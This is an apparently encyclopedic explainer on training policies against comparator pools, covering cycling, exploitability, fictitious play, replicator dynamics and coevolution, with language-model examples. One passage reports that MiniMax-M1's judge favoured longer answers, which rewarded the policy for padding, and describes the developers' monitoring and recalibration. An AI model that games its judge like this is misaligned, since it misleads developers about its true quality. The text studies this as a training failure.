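# Cycling and exploitation when policies are trained against pools of comparators

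## What does it mean to train a policy against a pool of comparators?

Some machine learning methods reward a system for beating a rival player, an older copy of itself, or a stored answer. Game-playing programs have long learned this way, mostly by playing against themselves. Developers of language models use the same idea for tasks such as creative writing, where no rule can mark an answer right or wrong but a reader can often say which of two answers is better.

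The language model MiniMax-M1 learned partly this way. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its developers generated candidate answers to each open-ended prompt with several models, then used a scoring system based on Swiss tournaments to pick the most suitable one to store. During training, MiniMax-M1 wrote its own answer to the prompt. Another model compared it with the stored answer and gave a reward of 1 if the new answer was better, 0 if the two were similar and −1 if the new answer was worse.

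The system in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. (In a game, the policy gives each situation a distribution over moves.) The stored answer is a *comparator*, meaning whatever the policy has to beat to earn its reward. A *comparator pool* is the set of comparators in use together with the rule for sampling from it, and the *judge* is the person or model that decides which response wins. Write $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ on prompt $x$, and $q$ for the distribution from which the pool supplies comparators. The *comparison reward* for a response is then its chance of winning:

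$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\right]$$

In practice the trainer uses the observed fraction of wins. The −1, 0, 1 scale in MiniMax-M1 carries the same information if a tie counts as half a win.

### The game behind the reward

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) treats such comparisons as a two-player game in which each player picks a policy and the payoff is the probability of winning. This can be awkward because wins can form a cycle, and rock, paper, scissors is the smallest example. Each entry below is the payoff to the player who chose the row.

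| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, since both have the same options. It is also *intransitive*, because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper, so no ranking of the three strategies can describe which beats which.

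A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given comparator or mixture of comparators. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is paper. It gains 0.5 from beating rock and loses 0.25 to scissors, for an average score of 0.25, while rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the equilibrium here, both players choose each option a third of the time. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent, though it may not win much either.

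*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its best response, averaged over the players. The rock-heavy player above has an exploitability of 0.25, a player who always chooses rock has 1, and the equal mixture has 0. With win probabilities as payoffs, an even contest is worth one half, and the exploitability of a policy is

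$$\max_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ordinary match results can hide how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, and played it against a solver designed to approach equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 per game. An opponent trained to beat it won about 2.2 per game, averaged over the two seats. The agent's exploitability, calculated exactly, was slightly higher than that of a player who acts at random.

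Exploitability is also limited, because it measures only the worst case. A strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness. In large games this is almost the only option, because computing an exact best response is infeasible.

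### Where comparators come from

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pool by its policies and a matrix whose rows give the probability that each policy trains against each of the others. This description covers most of the pools used in game research. In language model training, a comparator can also be a single response instead of a whole policy.

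- A fixed opponent, such as a scripted program or a frozen policy.
- The latest copy of the policy. This is the simplest form of *self-play*, which means training against current or past versions of the same policy.
- An *archive* of past policies. The trainer can draw from it uniformly or favour some members. In *ColosseumRL* (2019), each opponent had an 80% chance of being the latest copy and a 20% chance of being one of the older ones, so that the agent would not overfit to itself. Another rule favours the past policies that the current one most often loses to.
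- A *league*, which is a population of agents with different training roles that supply one another's opponents.
- Sibling samples. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the judge compares them with one another.
- Stored *reference outputs*, like the answers in the MiniMax-M1 case.

How the trainer samples from the pool matters as much as what the pool contains. Suppose the pool holds rock, paper and scissors, learned in that order. If the trainer draws only the newest, the best response is rock, which the policy has already played. If the trainer draws all three equally often, no strategy scores above zero on average, so switching strategies gains nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that finds this equal mixture by solving for the pool's equilibrium each time the pool grows.

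### How comparisons become a reward

With language models, each comparison takes time and money, so the number of comparisons is a design choice. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested several options on open-ended instructions. Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the judge was a copy of it. In the *pointwise* form, the judge scores each response alone. In the *all-pairs* form, it scores two siblings at a time from 0 to 10, and each response's reward is its average score over all its pairings. The *pivot* form picks one sibling at random and compares the others only with that one. The *listwise* form shows the judge more than two responses at once, in this case three. The judge saw each pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour a response for its position.

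The table gives the trained policy's win rates, in percent, on two parts of the ArenaHard 2.0 benchmark, where a different model (GPT-4.1) was the judge. The group counts assume eight responses per prompt, as in the study's training settings.

| Form of reward | Groups to judge per prompt | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | none | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 single responses | 5.3 | 12.4 |
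| Pivot | 7 pairs | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 28 pairs | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Listwise | 56 triplets | 10.1 | 13.1 |

On the hard prompts, training with more comparisons produced better policies, and neither pointwise nor pivot rewards improved on the starting model. On creative writing, every form of reward helped, and the differences among them are mostly within the error margins of one to two points. Using a pivot to reduce the number of comparisons therefore gives a weaker policy, but how much weaker depends on the task.

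Other recent methods differ in how they choose comparators and assign rewards. *Writing-Zero* (2025) also uses a randomly chosen sibling as a temporary standard for the whole group, explicitly to avoid depending on fixed external answers. A baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses the plain win rate over all pairs. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits the siblings into random pairs, so each response meets one opponent, and gives the largest reward to the shortest winner.

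When the reward is an answer's plain win rate against its siblings, every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the average reward in a group is always one half, however good the policy is. The reward can steer training but can't show whether the policy is improving. The average win rate against a stored answer can rise, which makes it tempting to treat as a measure of quality.

A stored answer brings a different difficulty, which is that the policy may almost never beat it. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *QUEST* when they trained agents to write research reports. Their first judge scored each report alone and gave close to full marks about half the time. They then had it declare a win, tie or loss against a report by a stronger model. The policy lost nearly every comparison, so the rewards fell towards zero and gave training no useful signal. They fixed this by scoring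 both reports on a detailed list of criteria and basing the reward on the policy's share of the combined score. A share of 0.5 or more earned the full reward, and shares down to 0.425 earned part of it. A comparator therefore has to be beatable, or the reward has to give credit for getting close.

One reason to accept these complications is that comparing responses often gives a better signal than scoring each one alone. *MatrixReward* (2026) tested its method with both pairwise judgments and independent scores, and the pairwise version scored 5.16 points higher on average across four benchmarks.

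### One score per response, and why it rules out cycles

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences does not keep a pool of comparators. It first compresses the comparisons into a reward model, which gives every response a single score $r(y)$. The link between scores and comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$\Pr(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and the larger the gap between their scores, the more the higher-scoring one is favored. Developers collect pairs in which a person chose one response over another, then adjust the scores to maximize the probability the model assigns to those choices.

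Such scores cannot represent a cycle. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, the differences $r(A)-r(B)$, $r(B)-r(C)$ and $r(C)-r(A)$ would all have to be positive, but they add up to zero. Given equal amounts of data on each pairing in rock, paper, scissors, the model fits best when it scores all three the same and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every pairing.

Munos and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Three equally large groups of people judge responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. One group always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, another always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, the third always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. Over the whole population, each of these preferences holds with probability 2/3, which makes a cycle, and the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. If the group that prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$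 is very slightly smaller than the others, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores $y_1$ slightly higher than the other responses. A policy that maximises this score produces only $y_1$, even though the population still prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ with probability of about 2/3.

A judge that sees both responses can produce cyclic preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes an alternative, the general preference model, that can also produce them. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes it, the model represents each response by a list of numbers instead of one number and computes a preference score from two of these lists. The score changes sign when the responses are swapped.

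### The comparator is not the anchor

Researchers use the word "reference" for two unrelated things, and confusing them makes many papers hard to follow. Besides a reward, most training recipes for language models include a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and describes it as typically a snapshot of the policy from before reinforcement learning. *Anchor policy* is a clearer name, because the policy being trained gets no reward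 for beating it.

A comparator and an anchor can each be used without the other. Xie and colleagues compare reports with stored ones but drop the drift penalty, so they have a comparator and no anchor. Training on mathematics problems with a simple answer check and a drift penalty has an anchor and no comparator. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports gains from a periodic "reference refresh", which replaces the anchor every few hundred updates or less. Those gains are not evidence for or against replacing stored answers.

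Aggarwal and colleagues use "reference" to mean the anchor, the pivot sibling, or the known correct answer to a problem. Their "reference-based" judge checks the response against the correct answer. That answer is not a comparator, because the policy has to match it rather than beat it.

### Opponents, stored answers and three kinds of failure

A learning opponent adapts, so if one player in rock-paper-scissors settles on paper, the other learns to play scissors. A stored answer stays the same however often it loses, and Timbers and colleagues note that fixing one player's policy turns a game into an ordinary single-agent problem. Sibling samples are more like a learning opponent, because they come from the current policy and change whenever it does.

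The other difference is how the winner is decided. The rules of a game determine that scissors beats paper, but in language model training a judge decides, usually another language model following a written prompt. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one such prompt, which tells the judge to compare a model's answer with a high-quality reference answer and name the better one. The judge can make errors, including errors that repeatedly favor the same kind of answer.

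*Cycling* is one of the three main ways that training against comparators can fail. The policy returns to earlier strategies instead of improving against all of them. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can happen in intransitive games when a policy trains against its latest copy. Cycling requires comparators that change, so it can't happen when each prompt has one stored answer, unless someone replaces those answers with newer outputs.

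*Overfitting to the comparators* can happen even when the pool never changes. A policy that trains only against rock learns to play paper every time, which earns the full reward but has the highest exploitability the game allows. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability because tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents that have only found one opponent's flaws.

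*Exploiting the judge* cannot happen in a game whose rules pick the winner correctly. *MiniMax-M1* reports that its judge preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning, which rewards the policy for padding. Varying the judge's training data, adding adversarial examples and refining its architecture often failed to prevent this once reinforcement learning began, according to the paper. The developers therefore monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better.

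## Why does training against the latest opponent go round in circles?

Suppose a policy for rock, paper, scissors trains against a frozen copy of itself until it finds the best response. The trainer then replaces the frozen copy with the new policy and starts again. If the first copy plays rock, the policy learns paper in the first round and scissors in the second. Each new policy wins every game against the one before it, but after the third round the policy plays rock again, and its exploitability has been 1 the whole time.

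Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that this kind of self-play assumes a policy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption fails almost at once in rock-paper-scissors, because scissors beats paper but loses to the rock that came before it.

### Answering the whole archive

One remedy is to keep the old opponents. In *fictitious play*, each new strategy is the best response to the whole archive of past strategies, all weighted equally. (The textbook version has two players, each answering the record of the other's moves. In a symmetric game, two players who start alike and break ties alike always make the same choice, so one archive is enough.)

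Let $n_R$, $n_P$ and $n_S$ be the numbers of rocks, papers and scissors in the archive. The total score of each option against the archive is then

$$\text{rock: } n_S - n_P \qquad \text{paper: } n_R - n_S \qquad \text{scissors: } n_P - n_R$$

If the archive starts with a single rock, paper scores 1, so the trainer adds a paper. Against one rock and one paper, paper still scores 1, while scissors scores 0 and rock −1, so the trainer adds another paper. Now paper and scissors tie on 1. If the trainer keeps the current choice in a tie, it adds a third paper. Scissors then leads by 2 to 1, so the policy switches to scissors. It chooses scissors six times, then rock nine times, then paper twelve times, and so on, with each run three longer than the last.

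The table shows the archive as these runs progress. In the last column, the archive is a mixed strategy that plays one of its entries at random.

| Run | Length | Rocks, papers, scissors in the archive | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| Scissors | 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| Rock | 9 | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| Paper | 12 | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |
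| Paper (100th run) | 300 | 5050, 5151, 4950 | 0.007 |

The runs get longer because a bigger archive takes longer to outweigh. When the policy switches to rock, rock leads with a score of 3 and paper is at −5. Each new rock adds 1 to paper's score, so paper takes the lead after nine rocks. Paper then has 4 and scissors has −7, so the next run lasts twelve papers.

The policy still cycles in the same order as before, but the leading score rises by only 1 per run, while the archive grows with the square of the number of runs. The mixture's exploitability therefore falls roughly as $0.8/\sqrt{t}$ for an archive of $t$ strategies, and the three shares each approach one third.

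*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that exploitability falls at least this fast, up to a constant factor, in a family of weighted rock-paper-scissors games with any number of strategies, however the trainer breaks ties. Some tie-breaking rules make it fall faster. If the trainer switches at every tie in the example above, the runs stay at three, the leading score never passes 1 and exploitability falls as $1/t$. The paper also proves that a fixed tie-breaking rule can achieve this faster rate in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

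### Where fictitious play settles, and where it doesn't

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way for a computer to find equilibria, and published it in 1951. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it works in two-player zero-sum games, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts. The players' average strategies converge to the set of equilibria from any starting point and under any tie-breaking rule.

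When a policy's payoff is its probability of winning, subtracting one half from every payoff makes the game zero-sum, so Robinson's theorem applies. But the theorem assumes exact best responses, and reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones.

The guarantee does not hold outside zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a family of three-by-three games in which fictitious play never settles. One such game is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 2 points, the loser gets 1, and both get nothing for a draw.

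The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each option a third of the time. But the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two players' points add up to 0 in a draw and 3 otherwise. If play starts with rock against scissors, it moves through the six pairings that have a winner in a fixed order, because the loser can always get 2 points instead of 1 by switching to the option that beats the winner's.

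The runs in Shapley's games grow exponentially. If each run is twice as long as the one before, the newest run always makes up about half of the record, so the averages keep swinging. In the ordinary, zero-sum version, each run is only three longer than the last, and the hundredth run makes up just 2% of the record. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, reproduced Shapley's cycle by simulation and reports that random starting strategies avoid it, so the failure depends partly on where play begins.

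Even in zero-sum games, convergence can be slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the distance from equilibrium always shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$, the rate in the worked example. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a ten-by-ten game in which the distance shrinks only as fast as $t^{-1/3}$ and no ties occur after the first step.

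Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ strategies on which fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/k}$, and they checked the construction in the proof checker Lean. They start from rock, paper, scissors and enlarge the game in stages, each time adding strategies that reset the relative scores after a long stretch of the old cycle, so that a longer stretch can begin.

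Getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes about 100 times as many steps in rock, paper, scissors, but 100 million times as many in the 76-strategy game, where the rate is $t^{-1/8}$. These are purpose-built games, and ordinary ones may converge much faster. Still, an archive that works in the limit may not work within a training budget.

### Small steps give orbits and spirals

Real training doesn't jump from one pure strategy to another. It shifts probability gradually towards whatever has been winning. A standard model of this is the *replicator dynamics*, which comes from evolutionary biology. Each option's probability grows in proportion to how well the option scores against the current policy. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, then

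$$\dot r = r(s-p), \qquad \dot p = p(r-s), \qquad \dot s = s(p-r)$$

Dividing each equation by its own probability and adding the three gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(rps) = \frac{\dot r}{r} + \frac{\dot p}{p} + \frac{\dot s}{s} = (s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r) = 0$$

So the product $rps$ never changes. It is 1/27 at equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so a policy that starts away from equilibrium can never reach it. The policy from the previous section, which plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, has a product of 1/32. It moves round a closed loop of policies with that same product, and its exploitability rises and falls between about 0.13 and 0.27 for as long as training lasts.

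Cycling occurs under many update rules. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study a large family of methods, including the replicator dynamics, in which each player favours the options with the best total payoff so far, while a regularizer keeps the policy from committing too sharply. In continuous time, if the game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Changing the regularizer changes the shape of the loop but doesn't stop the cycling. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares the quantity that stays constant as the players learn to the energy of a physical system, and interprets it as the players' total distance from equilibrium.

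Computers take steps of finite size, and this makes things worse. In the *multiplicative weights* update, the discrete counterpart of the replicator dynamics, the trainer multiplies each probability by an exponential of its score and then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$r' = \frac{r\,e^{\eta(s-p)}}{Z}, \qquad p' = \frac{p\,e^{\eta(r-s)}}{Z}, \qquad s' = \frac{s\,e^{\eta(p-r)}}{Z}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $Z$ is the sum of the three numerators. When the three equations are multiplied together, the exponents cancel and leave $r'p's' = rps/Z^3$. Because $e^u \ge 1+u$ for every $u$,

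$$Z \;\ge\; 1 + \eta\,[\,r(s-p) + p(r-s) + s(p-r)\,] = 1$$

with equality only at the equilibrium. The product therefore shrinks at every step, and the policy spirals outward. Starting from the rock-heavy policy, one step with $\eta = 1$ lowers the product from 0.0313 to 0.0298. Geometrically, each update moves in a straight line where the loop curves, so it lands slightly outside. A smaller step size slows the drift, but any fixed step size leads eventually to the edge, where at least one option has almost no probability.

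*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that policies under this update fail to stay near equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that strategies are still expected to move away from equilibrium when players update on sampled moves, which are noisy, instead of exact averages. These results don't transfer directly to language models, whose training usually includes a penalty that pulls the policy back towards an anchor.

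### The average can settle while the policy keeps moving

The replicator equations also imply that the policy's average over each full lap of the loop is exactly the equilibrium, even though the policy never passes through it. Integrating $\dot r / r = s - p$ over one lap gives the change in $\ln r$ on the left side, which is zero because $r$ is back at its starting value. So over a lap, the average of $s$ equals the average of $p$. The other two equations give the same result for the other pairs, so all three averages are one third.

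The contrast is sharper in fictitious play. After 100 runs, the mixture of all the strategies in the archive has an exploitability of 0.007, while the latest strategy, the *last iterate*, is still pure and has an exploitability of 1.

Many convergence theorems about learning in games concern only the players' average strategies over time. They usually work by bounding *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by sticking to the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. But as Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, low regret doesn't show whether a policy settles or cycles. In an example from Lazarsfeld and colleagues, gradient descent with a large, constant step size soon cycles through the pure strategies much as fictitious play does, while its average still approaches equilibrium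 at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{t}$.

Developers normally release the last version of a model, so if training is cycling, the strategy they release depends on when they happen to stop. To deploy the average strategy instead, they would have to keep the past policies and draw one at random for each game or prompt. Averaging the networks' weights does not reliably give the same result, because the resulting network may not behave like a mixture of the originals.

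Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, look for a training method whose final policy is close to equilibrium. In their experiments on small matrix games, self-play against the latest agent circled the equilibrium. They note that choosing a random past opponent resembles fictitious play, which guarantees only that the average of the policies approaches equilibrium. Their method trains several pairs of players at once and matches each player against the opponent in the current population that is hardest for it. They prove that the final policies approach equilibrium when the payoff is convex-concave, which is true of small matrix games but may not be true when the policies are neural networks.

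Even the average may never come to rest. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies zero-sum games in which one player has a whole range of equilibrium strategies. In this example the entries are the row player's winnings:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1/4 \\ 0 & 1 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The column player's best plan is the third column, which limits the row player to 1/4. The row player can guarantee that 1/4 by choosing the first row with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Moon proves that in games of this kind, if the row player starts with no record, its average strategy never settles on one point, however it breaks ties. This doesn't make the row player more exploitable, because all the equilibria give the same guarantee. But a developer who waits for the average to stop moving before ending training could wait forever.

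### Splitting a game into a ranking and a cycle

Few games are as circular as rock, paper, scissors, and few have no circularity at all. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of two parts, one that a ranking describes and one that is purely cyclic. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the probability that agent $v$ beats agent $w$, minus one half. Then

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w)$$

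The rating $f(v)$ is the average of $\phi(v,w)$ over all agents $w$ in the population, and $f(v)-f(w)$ is the *transitive* part of the game. The remainder, $c(v,w)$, is the *cyclic* part. For every agent it averages to zero over the population, so any advantage it gives against some opponents is offset by an equal disadvantage against others.

For example, three agents A, B and C have ratings of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and an added cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. The table gives the resulting chances of winning for two sizes of the cyclic part.

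| | Difference in ratings | Win chance, cyclic part 0.15 | Win chance, cyclic part 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.1 | 75% | 85% |
| B against C | 0.1 | 75% | 85% |
| A against C | 0.2 | 55% | 45% |

With the smaller cyclic part, A beats both B and C, so self-play that starts from C moves to B, then to A, and stays there. With the larger cyclic part, C beats A, so self-play returns to C and repeats the cycle forever, even though the ratings are the same in both games. A cyclic part therefore doesn't stop self-play from settling on the best policy unless it is large enough to reverse the result of some matchup.

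Even then, how exploitable the final policy is depends on where training stops. In the more cyclic game, A loses to its best response only 55% of the time, while B loses to its own 85% of the time. The equilibrium mix also doesn't follow the ratings. It is about 47% A, 47% C and only 7% B, although C has the lowest rating.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* applies the same split to language model preferences and proves that it is unique for a given population. Averaging over all opponents cancels the cyclic part and so determines the ratings up to a constant. Changing the population can change the ratings. If a second copy of C joins the more cyclic game, B's rating rises to 0.0875 and A's falls to 0.0625. B now ranks first, even though A still beats it 85% of the time and no policy has changed.

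The cyclic part also depends on the scale used for $\phi$. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. These numbers fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, yet the formula above gives a cyclic part of about 0.03. If $\phi$ is instead the logarithm of the odds of winning, which Balduzzi and colleagues also allow, the cyclic part is zero. So a small cyclic part measured in win probabilities isn't, by itself, evidence of a cycle.

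Self-play has clear advantages when the transitive part dominates. If outcomes depend only on the difference in ratings, the policy can in principle train against any opponent, because whatever improves it against one improves it against all. In practice, as Balduzzi and colleagues explain, a policy learns almost nothing from a much weaker opponent once it wins nearly every game. Self-play avoids this by supplying an opponent of about the same strength.

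### The spinning top hypothesis

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the extent to which strategies can be ranked, rather than beating one another in cycles, changes with skill. They picture the strategies of a game such as Go as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends because there are many ways to be mediocre but few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everybody.

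Czarnecki and colleagues reason that players enjoy a game when practice improves their results, which requires a strong transitive part, and when the game offers a variety of styles that counter one another. They argue that style matters less as players get stronger, until results depend mostly on skill.

Many games provably contain very long cycles of strategies. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss remain possible. It is then possible to build about $2^n$ strategies with any chosen pattern of wins and losses among them. Each strategy uses its opening moves to signal its own number and read its opponent's, looks up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and plays accordingly. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

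These strategies are very artificial and far from expert play, since they lose on purpose whenever the table specifies a loss. The proof shows that cycles exist, but not that training ever runs into them or that they become rare near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that it doesn't establish the spinning-top shape.

For that they ran experiments on nine games. In eight of them, including Connect Four and small versions of Go and Hex, they built about 1,000 agents per game from search programs of varying strength, some of them designed to lose. The ninth was the video game StarCraft II, for which they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar program. To measure the width of the top, they computed an equilibrium among all the agents, grouped the agents it used into one cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. The clusters were largest at middling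 skill in all nine games.

They also tested how many opponents it takes to escape the cycles. They started with a pool of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that could beat the pool on average. Runs with small pools went round in circles, but almost every run with a pool above a critical size reached the strongest agents. The critical size differed between games. A single opponent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no pool was large enough in a purely cyclic one.

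The reason a large pool helps is clearest under a stricter rule, where a newcomer must beat every member. If the pool contains a whole cluster, the newcomer can't belong to it, because no agent beats itself. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the newcomer must come from a stronger cluster. If clusters get smaller as strength increases, a policy that starts out strong, for instance by imitating experts, needs fewer opponents to keep improving.

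The evidence has several weaknesses. The boards were tiny, with Go played on three-by-three and four-by-four grids. Including agents that try to lose helps create the narrow bottom of the spinning top. The StarCraft agents came from a process that trained new agents to beat earlier ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the result may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft. On the small Go board, the strongest agents still formed clusters of more than one, so some variety of style remained useful among them.

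The hypothesis also fails for some games. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among several battlefields, the clusters grow with skill, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about which battlefield gets the most troops. Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, seems to follow the same pattern. Czarnecki and colleagues reply that researchers designed such games for study, not for fun. That defence limits the hypothesis to games designed to be enjoyable, so it may not apply to a judge's preferences between two written answers.

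## What did coevolution experiments find about cycling and forgetting?

Researchers in evolutionary computation encountered cycling long before anyone trained language models on comparisons. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, then copies the best ones with small random changes, or mutations, to make the next generation. *Competitive coevolution* uses two populations and scores each candidate by how well it does against members of the other. Each population is therefore the other's comparator pool, and both pools keep changing. The two populations are often called hosts and parasites, or predators and prey.

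Coevolution had an early success with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put any set of numbers in order. Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, recount how Hillis evolved networks for 16 numbers in 1990. When he tested the networks on random lists, most could soon sort most of the lists, and the best network had 64 steps. Hillis then let the lists evolve too, rewarding those that networks failed to sort. This produced a network with 61 steps, one more than the best network anyone had designed by hand.

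### Four failures in games of numbers

Coevolution often goes wrong, and in most applications it is hard to see why. In 2001 Watson and Pollack proposed "number games" simple enough to show the causes. In the simplest, each player is a single number. Selection depends only on a player's *subjective* fitness. As *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) explains, this is how many of the opponents it meets have a smaller number, while its *objective* fitness is the number itself.

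This game is enough to produce *disengagement*, in which one side wins so completely that scores no longer distinguish better individuals from worse ones within either population. Suppose one population's numbers run from 60 to 70 and the other's from 30 to 40. Everyone in the first population beats everyone in the second, so a 70 scores no better than a 60, and a 40 no better than a 30. Both populations then drift at random, and if mutations tend to lower the numbers, both get worse.

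*Cycling* requires a more complex game. In Watson and Pollack's intransitive game, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players compare only the position where their numbers are closest, and the higher number wins. For example, if A = (1, 7), B = (5, 5) and C = (2, 4), then A beats B by 7 to 5, B beats C by 5 to 4, and C beats A by 2 to 1. A population can therefore move from C to B to A and back to C, with each newcomer beating the player it replaces.

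Under the same rule, a population can get worse even though each new player beats the previous one. The player (6, 3) beats (5, 5), because the first numbers are closer and 6 is more than 5. Then (4, 4) beats (6, 3), because the second numbers are closer and 4 is more than 3. After these two wins, both numbers have fallen from 5 to 4. This happens because only the smaller difference decides each game, so a player can win despite a larger loss in the other number.

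Another game reverses the rule, so players compare the position where they differ most. Suppose the policy is (9, 5) and every opponent is (1, 5). The first number decides every game, so the policy can mutate to (10, 1) without losing any games. Coevolution researchers call this overfitting to the comparators *overspecialisation*. It is also *forgetting*, because the policy has lost an ability that its opponents had stopped testing. A new opponent of (8, 5) would beat (10, 1) on the second number, but would have lost to the earlier (9, 5).

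### Rewarding parasites for losing some of the time

Disengagement is most likely when a game favours one side, and Cartlidge and Bullock built a lopsided number game to study it. Each of 25 hosts was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its strength was the number of ones. Each of 25 parasites had two such strings, and its strength was the number of positions where at least one string had a one. A random host therefore had a strength of about 50, and a random parasite about 75.

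With the usual scoring, parasites earn fitness in proportion to their wins. Both sides improved at first, but by about generation 75 the parasites were winning every game. Both populations then decayed towards the strength of random strings, and they stayed disengaged until about generation 450.

The remedy is based on diseases such as the common cold, which spread when people meet and so do better if their hosts stay active. Cartlidge and Bullock reduced their parasites' *virulence* by giving a parasite the most fitness when hosts won 25% of the games, and less when hosts won more or fewer. The two populations then stayed engaged, and both reached a higher standard than before. When the parasites got a third string, the usual scoring led to permanent disengagement, while every run with reduced virulence stayed engaged.

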